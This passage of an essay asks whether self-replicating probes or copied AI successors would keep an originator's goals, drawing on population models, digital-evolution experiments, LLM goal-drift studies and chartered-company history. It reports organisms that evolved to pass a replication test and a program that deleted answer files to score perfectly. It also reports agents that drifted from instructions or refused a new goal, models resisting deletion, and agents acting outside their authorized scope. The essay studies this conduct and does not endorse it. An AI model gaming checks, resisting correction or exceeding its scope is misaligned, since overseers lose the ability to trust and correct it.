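times the slower strain's speed. For an advantage of 1%, this is 14%, so a slight advantage brings surprisingly quick gains at first. But a round frontier gets longer as it moves outward, and the faster strain has to capture an edge that keeps growing. Between the radius r₀ where it starts and a later radius r, each side of its sector gains an angle, in radians, of

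√(s(2 + s)) × ln(r/r₀)

Because of the logarithm, each gain takes longer than the last. The sectors formed by a yeast mutant that grew about 18% faster in liquid fitted these curves closely.

The galaxy's disc is thin compared with its width, so the formula should roughly describe a race across it. In the table, the expansion starts at the centre of the galaxy and proceeds in hops of 10 light-years, and one deviant arises after the first hop. The middle column gives the time to parity in a well-mixed population, starting from one deviant in a million.

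| Deviants' advantage | Generations to parity if well mixed | Share of the frontier gained by 50,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | all of it, by 9,500 light-years |
| 1% | 1,400 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 14,000 | 12% |
| one in a trillion | 1.4 × 10^13 | 0.0004% |

An expansion reaches 50,000 light-years after 5,000 generations. By then, deviants with a 1% advantage in a well-mixed population would outnumber faithful machines by four quadrillion to one. On an expanding frontier, however, faithful machines would still hold most of the territory. Deviants would not hold the whole frontier until it was 42 billion light-years out, well beyond any galaxy that a probe could reach.

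That is the outcome for a single early deviant. Most deviants would arise later, because most colonies are far from the centre, and each would gain less. In an evenly filled disc, a deviant with a 1% advantage gains about 2% of the final frontier on average, so fifty of them could take most of it. If one founding in a million went wrong, the galaxy would contain about 100,000 deviants, and the faithful would lose most of the frontier if even one deviant in 2,000 had this advantage. With an advantage of one in a trillion, no deviant would gain as much as the distance between two neighbouring stars. Shulman's reply therefore works if the safeguards cause almost no delay or if deviants are extremely rare. If neither is true, deviants could still win Hanson's race.

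A 1% advantage in speed may be hard to get, though. When flight takes up half of each generation, a probe that builds its copies 1% faster advances its frontier only 0.5% faster. Saving resources for other purposes may also slow a faithful colony very little. Suppose the colony with 1,000 long-range probes had kept back a tenth of its resources and launched 900. To still expect one arrival on average, it would have to shorten its hops by 100 light-years. Over the whole width of the galaxy, its frontier would fall only 2.4 light-years behind. It would fall further behind if the resources it kept back could have made its probes faster rather than more numerous.

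Luck also matters more at a frontier than in a mixed population. When Korolev and colleagues mixed two equally fit strains in a ratio of 1 to 50, these also separated into sectors, because the few cells that happened to be at the edge became the ancestors of everything beyond it. In the same way, a deviant with no advantage could inherit a region of the galaxy. The formula doesn't account for this, or for the chance that a faster deviant dies out before its sector is established.

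For two separate colonies, like Shulman's civilizations, Korolev and colleagues give the time that the faster one takes to surround the slower one as

t = l / (v × s)

where l is the distance between their starting points and v is the slower one's speed. The true time would be longer, because the formula ignores the detour that the faster colonists have to make around occupied territory. If the Locusts start 10 light-years from the Eudaimonians and are faster by one part in a trillion, they need to travel at least 10 trillion light-years to surround them. That is more than a thousand times as far as the galaxies Shulman thought probes could reach.

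### Probes that eat other probes

A deviant might do better by taking machines that others have built, as Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj feared. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) simulated this predation to see whether it could explain why nobody has found any probes.

He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of ordinary probes at a star, which are the prey, and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Without travel between stars, the equations are

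dR/dt = b_R R (1 − R/K) − d_R R P

dP/dt = b_P R P − d_P P

The prey copy themselves at a rate b_R, which slows as they approach K, the number the star's resources can support. Predators destroy prey at a rate d_R, turn prey into more predators at a rate b_P, and die off at a rate d_P. They can't reproduce without prey.

Forgan placed 500 stars in a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre. He connected them with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins them all. Both kinds of probe travel along these links, and fewer travel between stars that are farther apart. In the main simulation, b_R is 0.6, d_R is 1.33, b_P and d_P are both 1, and K is 20, with time measured in millions of years. One star starts with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and the others start empty.

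The two populations rise and fall in turn about every 9 million years, in swings that shrink until the numbers settle. One can find the final numbers at each star by setting both equations to zero and ignoring the small flows between stars:

R = d_P / b_P = 1

P = (b_R / d_R) × (1 − R/K) = 0.43

This gives 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. When Forgan made travel between stars a million times rarer, the galaxy took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When he varied the prey's growth rate, the resources or the amount of travel between stars, the numbers kept oscillating. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, so he concluded that predators cannot explain the lack of visible probes.

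Each star in this model could support 20,000 prey, so the predators still remove 95% of the possible population, though they don't come close to emptying the galaxy. The number of survivors depends only on the predators' own rates, d_P and b_P. If predators died off ten times more slowly, only 100 prey would be left at each star. Forgan did not derive these rates from any probe design, and he assumed that raw material never runs out and that predators never eat one another. He argues more generally that predators that live only on prey tend to starve before they can eat them all.

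Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that predators wouldn't have to starve, because a mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids as its ancestors had. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, they proposed

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α, β, δ and γ correspond to Forgan's b_R, d_R, b_P and d_P. The new terms are A, the rate at which predators copy themselves from raw material, and B, the rate at which mutation turns prey into predators. The model has no resource limit because the limit was assumed to be very high.

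The main example uses α = 1, β = 0.5, δ = 0.1, γ = 0.2, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, with both populations starting at 300. The prey quickly die out, while the predators multiply about as fast as ordinary probes would without mutation. By the first equation, the prey decline whenever y is above (α − B)/β, which is only about 2 here. Since A is larger than γ, the predators can multiply on rock alone, so they eventually pass this threshold whatever its value. The result is the same when B is zero, so one mutation is enough to cause it.

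Both papers therefore conclude that predators would not rid the galaxy of probes, but the two outcomes would be very different for an originator. In Forgan's model, faithful probes survive alongside the predators, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model, deviants fill the galaxy and no faithful probes are left.

Chen and colleagues regard this second outcome as a success, since the purpose of a replicator is to replicate. They even advise against a safeguard that stops a probe from gathering material when it no longer recognises its relatives. Linking recognition to gathering might let one mutation damage both and produce a predator that can live only on its ancestors. The total number of probes would then oscillate or level off instead of growing exponentially. An originator that cared more about its goals than about the number of probes might prefer such predators, because they would have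 to leave some faithful probes alive.

The model of Chen and colleagues does not include distance, which might save some of the prey. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) repeats Wiley's argument that predators would struggle to catch probes that are always moving outward at the same top speed as the predators. Probes that stayed behind to watch a star would be easier to catch. The argument fits the paper's own simulation, in which probes collect material and build their copies in flight.

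It is weaker if probes have to stop and build, because a predator that takes over finished machinery could make shorter stops. If both travel at a tenth of light speed in hops of 10 light-years, a frontier that stops for 100 years after each hop would advance at 5% of light speed, while predators that stop for 50 years would advance at 6.7%. Predators that started 1,000 light-years behind would catch up in 60,000 years.

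### Probes that defend themselves

The probes in both models have little intelligence and don't recognise danger, warn one another or fight back. Chen and colleagues mention self-defence only as a science-fiction possibility. Yet an originator's successors would probably be able to reason. Forgan's equations give some idea of how much this might matter. If defence makes prey harder to eat, b_P falls and more prey survive. Once b_P is below d_P/K, which is a twentieth of the b_P he used, predators can't replace themselves even at a star full of prey, and they die out.

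Defence would help less against predators that can also mine. In Chen and colleagues' equations, it only delays the end of the faithful colonies, because nothing limits the predators' numbers. A real star system would limit them, so faithful colonies might survive.

Colonies would have time to prepare for predators, because a radio warning crosses 10 light-years in 10 years, while a predator travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 100. If Hanson was right that settled stars take few resources to defend, predators would mostly threaten new colonies.

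Intelligence would help the deviants as well. A deviant that knew its relatives' codes and procedures might be able to persuade them to join it, or pretend to be delivering an upgrade, instead of attacking them. Faithful colonies would need time to check such visitors, and any delay would make them fall behind at the frontier. The predator-prey models leave this out because a mutation in them changes only what a probe consumes.

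However, competition might sometimes favour colonies that stay faithful to their originator's goals. Hanson suggests that an intense race could select for groups of neighbouring colonies that work together, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same star. Faithful colonies would have less reason to cheat one another than deviants that preyed on their own relatives. Neither his equations nor the predator-prey models cover whether cooperation would save faithful colonies more time than they would lose to their safeguards.

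## Experiments with digital organisms and AI agents

Forgan, like Chen and colleagues, wrote predators into the equations. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) described filling a simulated computer with programs that could only copy themselves. Programs that lived off the others soon appeared, although nobody had written them.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. He started it with one 80-instruction program that measures its own length, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself there. The copies do the same. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mainly the oldest and those that make the most errors.

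Ray deliberately turned on mutation in Tierra, so the system can show what may happen after probes mutate, but not how often they would. Tierra flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which puts an error in between 3% and 8% of the first program's copies. An originator that wants 99% of its lineages intact across the galaxy can tolerate about one wrong founding in a million.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed, or roughly ten generations. A single flipped bit can produce one. Programs in Tierra find the parts of their own code by searching for short marker patterns, and the error turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error measures itself as only 45 instructions long, so its daughter has no copying routine. The daughter can still reproduce by finding and running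 a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting one another's code but not from running it.

Where conditions favour short programs, the parasites outcompete their hosts until hosts become scarce. The two populations then rise and fall in turn, as in Forgan's model. Some programs evolved immunity, and one parasite evolved a way around it. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves, which wiped out the parasites.

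A parasite in Tierra has to find a host within a few hundred instructions of itself. A probe that lost its factory on the way to a new star would have no host there and would fail. But a settled star system would contain many machines, and if they shared factories, a faulty one could survive on the others' equipment.

Ray also designed Tierra's programming language to tolerate mutation. Ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks a program. An originator could make its probes' code as brittle as possible, so that a corrupted copy would stop working instead of becoming a deviant. Along with error correction, this would leave very little variation for selection to act on.

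It would have to do this from the start, though. Once Tierra had parasites, evolution continued even with mutation switched off, because the parasites made inexact copies and moved pieces of code between programs. To stop evolution, Ray also had to require every program to produce exact copies. Probes that exchanged software could mix their code in the same way, even if each copied itself perfectly.

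### Ofria's replication test

Rejecting bad copies can also go wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, so mutation was again part of the design. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

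Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs for every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some tasks sped up replication, and the organisms then evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster than its parent.

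These organisms had no intelligence, so they could not have known they were being tested. An originator that screened every new probe before launch could run into the same problem, because the deviants that spread would be the ones that happened to pass. Repeating the test helps mainly against frequent faults. A probe that misbehaves half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests, but one that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 90% chance.

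The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each lineage and immediately deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. An interstellar civilization would need a supervisor in every star system to do the same, and that supervisor would usually have come from the same parent as the machine it was watching.

Lehman and colleagues selected their anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such failures are. In a worse case from the collection, one program being evolved to repair software deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. Similarly, if a single deviant damaged a colony's testing equipment, every later deviant could be approved.

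### AI agents with competing goals

Unlike digital organisms, which tend to replicate but have no goal that an originator could give them, language-model agents are assigned goals, at least in the form of instructions. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and an agent is a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four such agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Their standing instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and the available stocks forced them to choose between the two. A run under pressure lasted 30 steps, each a quarter of trading. The agents received news of competitors' success, complaints from investors and staff, and distracting technical questions. No message ordered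 them to change their goal, but agents that drifted from it then received favourable news about their new strategy.

Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that an agent invested according to its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, would give a drift score of 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With the emissions goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions told the agents to completely ignore the competing goal.

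A second experiment resembles Shulman's plan for probes that expand first and pursue their real purpose later. The agents had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to their real goal of cutting emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps.

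The agents were worse at undoing their earlier actions. They often kept the high-emission stocks from the first phase, although their instructions were to sell them. Probes with the same weakness might begin the right projects when the expansion ended but leave much of the machinery of expansion running.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone doesn't seem to have caused it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a probe designed like these agents would be prone to drift after thousands of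 generations of doing nothing but expanding.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the profit goal in the same simulation, with more explicit instructions and ten runs per experiment. The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps under pressure. The more explicit instructions can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4o mini received them too and still drifted.

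Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. "Thinking" versions of a model write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model taking over | What it usually did |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking versions | Identified the assigned goal but pursued it imperfectly |
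| Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard version | Continued the drift and often increased it |

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's record included a 32-step first phase with a different goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most other models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, most models recovered fully after taking over, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

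These results matter for colonies that try to prevent drift by resetting their systems or restarting a stored judge. A restarted mind needs the colony's records to learn what has happened. If its predecessor had drifted, those records would contain many examples of the wrong behaviour, and the restarted mind might follow them even though its own copy of the goals was perfect.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether an agent would accept a new goal. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, they rewrote its standing instructions to call for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A colony that has long followed one order from home might likewise not respond to a revised one.

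### Instructions and trained values

Agents also drift more easily in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule to follow through 12 programming tasks, and ran each experiment ten times. The code's comments contained arguments against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini never broke it at the start but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which put security ahead of speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed both rules.

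Another rule required the agents to leave personal data in their output. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 followed it reliably until comments in the code raised privacy concerns, and then broke it often. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, exporting personal data despite instructions to protect privacy.

Saebo and colleagues attribute the pattern to values the models had already learned, such as concern for security and privacy. If so, GPT-5 mini was moving from its instructions towards the values it learned in training, and its developer might approve even if the user did not. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no general criterion for goal drift and no settled way to tell it from acceptable adaptation.

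An originator would therefore do better to train its goals into its probes than to write them into instructions that conflict with the training. But none of these experiments measures how stable trained goals are. Arike and colleagues say they tested only goals given in instructions.

Longer runs fail in less regular ways. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but that every model sometimes fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's working memory was. An originator could extrapolate from a steady decline, but sudden breakdowns in a minority of runs are much harder to predict.

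*The Horizon Gap* also describes how agents can lose safety rules when they summarize their records to save space. A summary that keeps only what is useful for the current task is likely to leave out a rule that hasn't come up for a long time. A ban on mining living planets could be lost this way, since a lineage might pass through hundreds of lifeless systems before the ban applied.

In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorized scope.

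### Traits that pass between models

A colony that wanted better successors might train new minds instead of copying its own. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that training can pass on a trait that is never mentioned in the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They did not find the effect when teacher and student were built from different base models, the general-purpose networks that developers adapt for particular uses.

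Parent and daughter probes would probably share a base model, so this condition would often hold. A deviant probe's mineral surveys might then influence any related probe that trained on them, and searching the data for suspicious content would find nothing.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it mainly in two small models whose training they could control. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small addition to it. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size, and it vanished when the researchers trained the whole network.

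The effect also depended on the text before the question. In one experiment, the teacher favored wolves. Without training on the teacher's numbers, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, this rose to 50.4% when the question followed the same standard introduction as in training, but only to 12.9% without it.

An originator could therefore reduce this risk by controlling how its successors train, but it shouldn't assume the risk is zero. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, and Nief and colleagues could not examine how that service trains models.

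Repeated training may also cause damage that a single transfer does not reveal. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, notes that training data can become distorted when models repeatedly learn from other models' output. The severity depends partly on whether real data remain available. Colonies would have plenty of real data about their own star systems, but after a few generations they might have none about what the originator wanted.

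### What models want to preserve

Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed system would try to keep its goals. Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that what a model tries to keep depends on what it has learned to mean by "I". They trained versions of five models to identify with their numerical parameters, the current running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version's 1,200 training dialogues described what the model was but expressed no wishes or intentions.

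Hao and Ho then gave the models written scenarios and had them choose between options. Models that identified with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to refuse a proposal to delete them. Models that identified with their goal became 8 points more likely to refuse a new goal. Those that identified with their family became less likely to resist a change of goal than before training. Models that identified with something that can exist in several places at once, such as a goal, tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves if they had control over it.

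A probe that identified with its goal would have some appeal to an originator because it might readily let a healthy copy replace it. These models agreed to let an identical system replace them in 95% of responses, compared with 47% for untrained models. But the probe would also protect any mistake in its goal, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. The experiment is weak evidence about what probes would do, since the models only chose between written options and never built anything.

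### From days to millennia

At 50 tokens a second, a Vending-Bench run of 20 million tokens would take about five days. A single 200-year generation would last about 16,000 times as long. In the experiments on inheritance, Menon and colleagues tested only one handover between agents, and Nief and colleagues tested only one transfer from teacher to student.

Tierra ran for about as many generations as a probe lineage would need. The longest runs lasted 2.86 billion instructions, or very roughly 9,000 generations. In the long runs where selection favoured neither short nor long programs, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between about 600 and 4,700 generations. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them in fewer than ten generations. An observer who stopped after 500 generations would have concluded that the population was stable.

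But Ray built Tierra to evolve, and developers train language models to respond to whatever text they receive. Neither tried to keep one set of goals fixed for as long as possible. These experiments can't rule out that a civilization could do far better if it made this its main design aim.

They can't confirm it either, because they include too few trials. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs without a wrong purchase show only, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 80 runs. If a probe went wrong once in 80 generations, a lineage would, on average, become deviant about 800 light-years from home.

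## The historical record of agents sent far away

Distant agents can go wrong in several ways, and the common argument that interstellar civilizations can't last because colonies always break away lumps these together. The reasoning is that Britain lost most of its American colonies when a letter took only a month or two to cross the Atlantic, so colonies that wait centuries for a letter would presumably leave too. Better evidence comes from the chartered companies, which held monopolies from European governments on trade with distant regions. They sent people out with written orders, and much of their correspondence is about how those people disobeyed.

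Economists describe the companies' difficulty as a principal-agent problem. A principal appoints an agent to act for it, but the agent has interests of its own and knows things the principal can't observe. An originator would be the principal of its successors, although the successors might start without separate interests.

### Private trade in the English company

The English East India Company's directors in London sent ships to trading posts in Asia, where resident merchants called factors bought goods for them. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) studied 4,572 of the company's voyages between 1601 and 1833. The posts were often six to eight months from London, so getting an answer to a question took at least a year, and the company could take several years to punish anyone.

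Most employees wanted to make a fortune, and they had reason to hurry because 15% to 20% of them died each sailing season. If a complaint and its reply took two seasons, about a third of the people concerned would be dead before the reply arrived.

The usual offence was private trade. Factors used company money for their own ventures, and crews smuggled goods into England. Many captains stayed in Asia long after they should have sailed for home, carrying goods from port to port for their own profit. The company leased its ships and had to pay for late returns, which may have cost it up to 36% of its profits in some seasons. The company struggled to find out who was responsible, because the officers who carried the factors' reports to London had spent months together at sea and could agree on a story.

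The company was no more honest with the government. A decree required a chaplain on every ship over 500 tons, so the company reported tonnages of 499 to avoid carrying one. This satisfied the rule on paper but defeated its purpose, much as digital organisms did when they evolved to pass Ofria's replication test.

At first the company relied on oaths and on bonds, money that employees would forfeit if they broke their contracts. A first mate who had sworn the oath and given a bond of several hundred pounds wrote in 1682 that he would leave it to people's consciences to judge how they had kept the oath. He later became a private trader. By 1680 the company had stopped trading between Asian ports and left that trade to individuals, and it allowed officers and seamen space in the hold for their own goods.

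This concession may have given the company more control than the oaths had. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concluded that private trade and dismissals made the contracts work, while salaries and bonds did little. An employee who was making good money on the side had a lot to lose. Suppose he earns y a year, expects to serve N more years, and has a chance p of being caught if he cheats the company. If it takes D years for his dismissal to arrive, cheating costs him on average

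p × y × (N − D)

In an invented example, an agent makes £1,000 a year in private profits, has ten years left to serve, and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, with a delay of two years before dismissal. His expected loss from dismissal is £1,600. If he had only a £50 salary to lose, it would be £80. A threat of dismissal can therefore still deter an agent despite a two-year delay, but it can't if the delay is longer than the rest of his career.

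Freedom to trade may also have attracted better recruits. In *Job design and the benefits of private trade*, Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004) argue that when people care about their reputations, giving them discretion can strengthen their incentives and deter less able candidates.

Erikson and Bearman are less impressed with the company's methods. They point out that cargo space for trade between Asian ports gave captains another reason not to go home. The disagreement may come partly from differences between the jobs of captains and factors. Shipowners could sell the captaincy of a leased ship, and the company did not fully reform this practice until the 1780s, so it had less power over captains than over its own factors.

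The captains' disobedience eventually benefited the company. Their detours joined separate Asian markets into one network, which helped the English overtake their Dutch rivals. Erikson and Bearman find no sign that the directors planned this, since they kept demanding "speedy passage" in their letters. An originator can't count on similar luck. The company wanted profit, which private trade happened to increase in the long run, but a probe that mines a living planet has done what its originator wanted to prevent.

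### The Dutch headquarters in Batavia

The Dutch East India Company faced a similar delay, since the voyage from the Netherlands to Batavia, now Jakarta, took around eight months. The company therefore governed its Asian trade from Batavia, so that most posts could get a decision without waiting for Europe. Forethought's central interpreter would serve the same purpose if an originator placed one in every region of the galaxy.

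The sociologist Julia Adams described in 1996 how this control weakened. In Erikson and Bearman's account, which draws on her work, the authorities in Batavia protected their existing income and neglected new markets, especially direct trade with China. Batavia also became a centre of consumption and corruption that drained the company's profits. Placing a headquarters nearer the agents had shortened the delay, but the officials who ran it were also agents, and they were still eight months from their own principals.

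The Dutch East India Company's one strong hold over its employees was their wish to go home rich. They normally sent money to Europe by paying it to the company in Asia and collecting it in the Netherlands, and the company limited how much it would accept. Adams found that the Dutch company's controls broke down as the English East India Company's presence gave employees more ways to send money home.

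*In the Shadow of the Company* (Nierstrasz, 2008) disputes the idea that private trade ruined the Dutch East India Company. The company's directors thought strict supervision would cost more than leaving employees some freedom, and they expected something in return for that freedom. The governor of Ceylon, for instance, had to help pay for the yearly embassy to the king of Kandy. In 1743 Governor-General Van Imhoff legalized part of the private trade within Asia. His successor, Mossel, took back some of these privileges and set detailed rules tying fortunes to rank. Only the governor-general, for example, could ride in a glass coach with four horses. Employees accepted the new rules grudgingly and looked for ways around them.

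In Nierstrasz's view, much of what looked like corruption resulted from the company's decline rather than causing it. The figures he cites fit this view but don't prove it. In the seventeenth century, employees sent home 30 million guilders through the company, about 12% of the purchase value of the Asian goods it shipped to Europe. In the eighteenth, they sent 207 million, or 31%. The company used this money to finance its trade, so it came to depend on its employees' fortunes, which it was supposed to limit.

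The best way to keep employees loyal also changed with the company's rules. *Agents with Principles* studies desertion in the records of more than half a million Dutch company seafarers. Monitoring reduced desertion while the company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command. When the company put private trade first, social bonds among the men worked better. An originator that fixes its safeguards before launch would have to guess which of these conditions its colonies will be in.

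Agents can also change what their principal wants. On a standard account that Erikson and Bearman summarize, English private traders in India drew the company, and then the British government, into politics by trying to avoid local taxes, and neither could withdraw. The company had been founded to trade but became a colonial power. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, its employees grew rich so quickly that it could no longer manage them. Nierstrasz describes how they bought cotton cloth of any quality to get their money home, until so much lay unsold in Europe that the company nearly went bankrupt. Distant successors could likewise change an originator's goals through what they send back, and a scheme that preserves goals only in the colonies would not prevent this.

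### Recruitment on Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company bought furs at posts in what is now northern Canada. Ice closed the bay for most of the year and the supply ships normally came once each summer, so a manager who missed the ship could wait two years for an answer. Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argue in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* that the company understood the problem of controlling distant managers and designed its contracts, control systems and the social life of its posts to limit it. Historians had often concluded that such delays made control impossible.

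Pay explains some of this. The manager of one post earned £50 in 1690, and the company sent claret, hock and sherry for managers' tables. According to a University of Oxford case study, generous yearly rewards discouraged the chief factors from trading on the side. The company also recruited in the Orkney Islands, off the north coast of Scotland. War with France had made men scarce in London, but Carlos and Nicholas suggest that hiring Orkney men may also have eased tensions in the small, crowded posts.

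Employees still traded privately. According to *‘Covenant Servants’*, a history of the company's contracts, they could trap or trade on their own account and split the proceeds with the company or with the captain of the supply ship, which was the main link with London. *Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies*, a comparison with the East India Company, concludes that distant employees of both companies more often served their own interests than their employer's. Bonds seem to have worked no better on Hudson Bay than in Asia. There is therefore stronger evidence that the company had a sensible plan than that the plan worked.

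Still, recruitment is the control that an originator could copy most directly. Recruiters look for people who already want what the employer wants, while pay and dismissal influence people who want something else. An originator that builds its successors can try to give them the goals that a recruiter has to look for. It needs to do this because it could not easily pay or dismiss a probe that finds its own materials and never returns.

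### Settlers and their descendants

Company employees mostly hoped to return to Europe, but settlers stay, and their children grow up never having known the place that sent them. Cameron Smith, an anthropologist at Portland State University, considers what would happen to such people on starships that take several generations to arrive. He argues that culture evolves as genes do, because people copy ideas with variations and some versions spread more than others. But culture changes much faster than genes and in a less orderly way, so its course is harder to predict.

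Changes in a society's values aren't random, however. Anthropologists have identified more than 50 "human universals", matters that every culture regulates in some way, such as killing, property and family structure. How a society gets its food influences how it regulates some of them. Hunter-gatherers are usually fairly egalitarian, while farming societies often have social ranks. A settlement that had to change its way of living could therefore end up with different ideas about who deserves what, even if nobody intended it.

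To limit the risks, Smith would send large populations and keep them in familiar arrangements, with families in villages and towns instead of barracks. Healthy populations of mammals rarely fall below 5,000, and he would double or triple the number of people who set out, to allow for plague or another catastrophe. He offers these as early guidelines. His essay contains no measured case of an isolated group of settlers whose values diverged.

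Smith's reasoning applies less to machines. Probes would do much the same work at every star, so they would have fewer changes to adapt to. They could also start with identical minds, while every human child has to learn a culture from scratch. But probes that learned from one another would have something like a culture, and selection among their ideas could begin even if the probes were copied without error.

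Isolation can also protect unusual customs. Forethought gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it had little contact with the outside world. Its government adopted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

### Why governments have fallen

Forethought cites the Japanese case when discussing why past governments did not last. Foreign powers overthrew some of them, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire, which fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. Other countries can also weaken a government without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier. Forethought expects a world government to remove this kind of threat. The threat could return once a civilization settles other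 stars, because a neighbouring colony that had drifted would in effect be a foreign power.

Leaders also age and die, and their successors may want different things. Caplan considers this by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. Machines that don't age would avoid the problem of succession, but this may add less stability than it seems to.

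New technology can change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Forethought thinks technology would stop changing values once a civilization had invented every major technology, or earlier if one group were so dominant that no invention could help its rivals enough to matter. An originator might therefore wait until its technology had stopped changing before sending out its first probe.

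The remaining cause is rebellion. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and loyal machines in those jobs would prevent this. Others succeed despite everything the government's supporters can do, and preventing these rebellions takes overwhelming force. A dominant government on one planet might have that force, but an originator would not have it in a distant star system, where the colony controls all the factories and reinforcements would take centuries to arrive.

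Forethought cites these causes to argue that past instability is not strong evidence that stability is impossible. They support that conclusion, but a society of machines without the known causes of collapse in human governments might still collapse for other reasons.

### Traders and copied successors

The companies' troubles began with interests their agents already had, not with value drift. A captain who traded for himself had wanted to get rich before he signed his contract, and the next captain wanted the same. Forethought makes the general point that people can delegate work only to other people, who also want things like survival and status, while AI systems could be designed to pursue their assigned goals more single-mindedly. If an originator built such systems, and each successor passed the goals on intact, the main cause of the companies' losses would be absent. The claim that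 colonies always break away is based on agents with interests of their own, so it isn't conclusive about copied successors.

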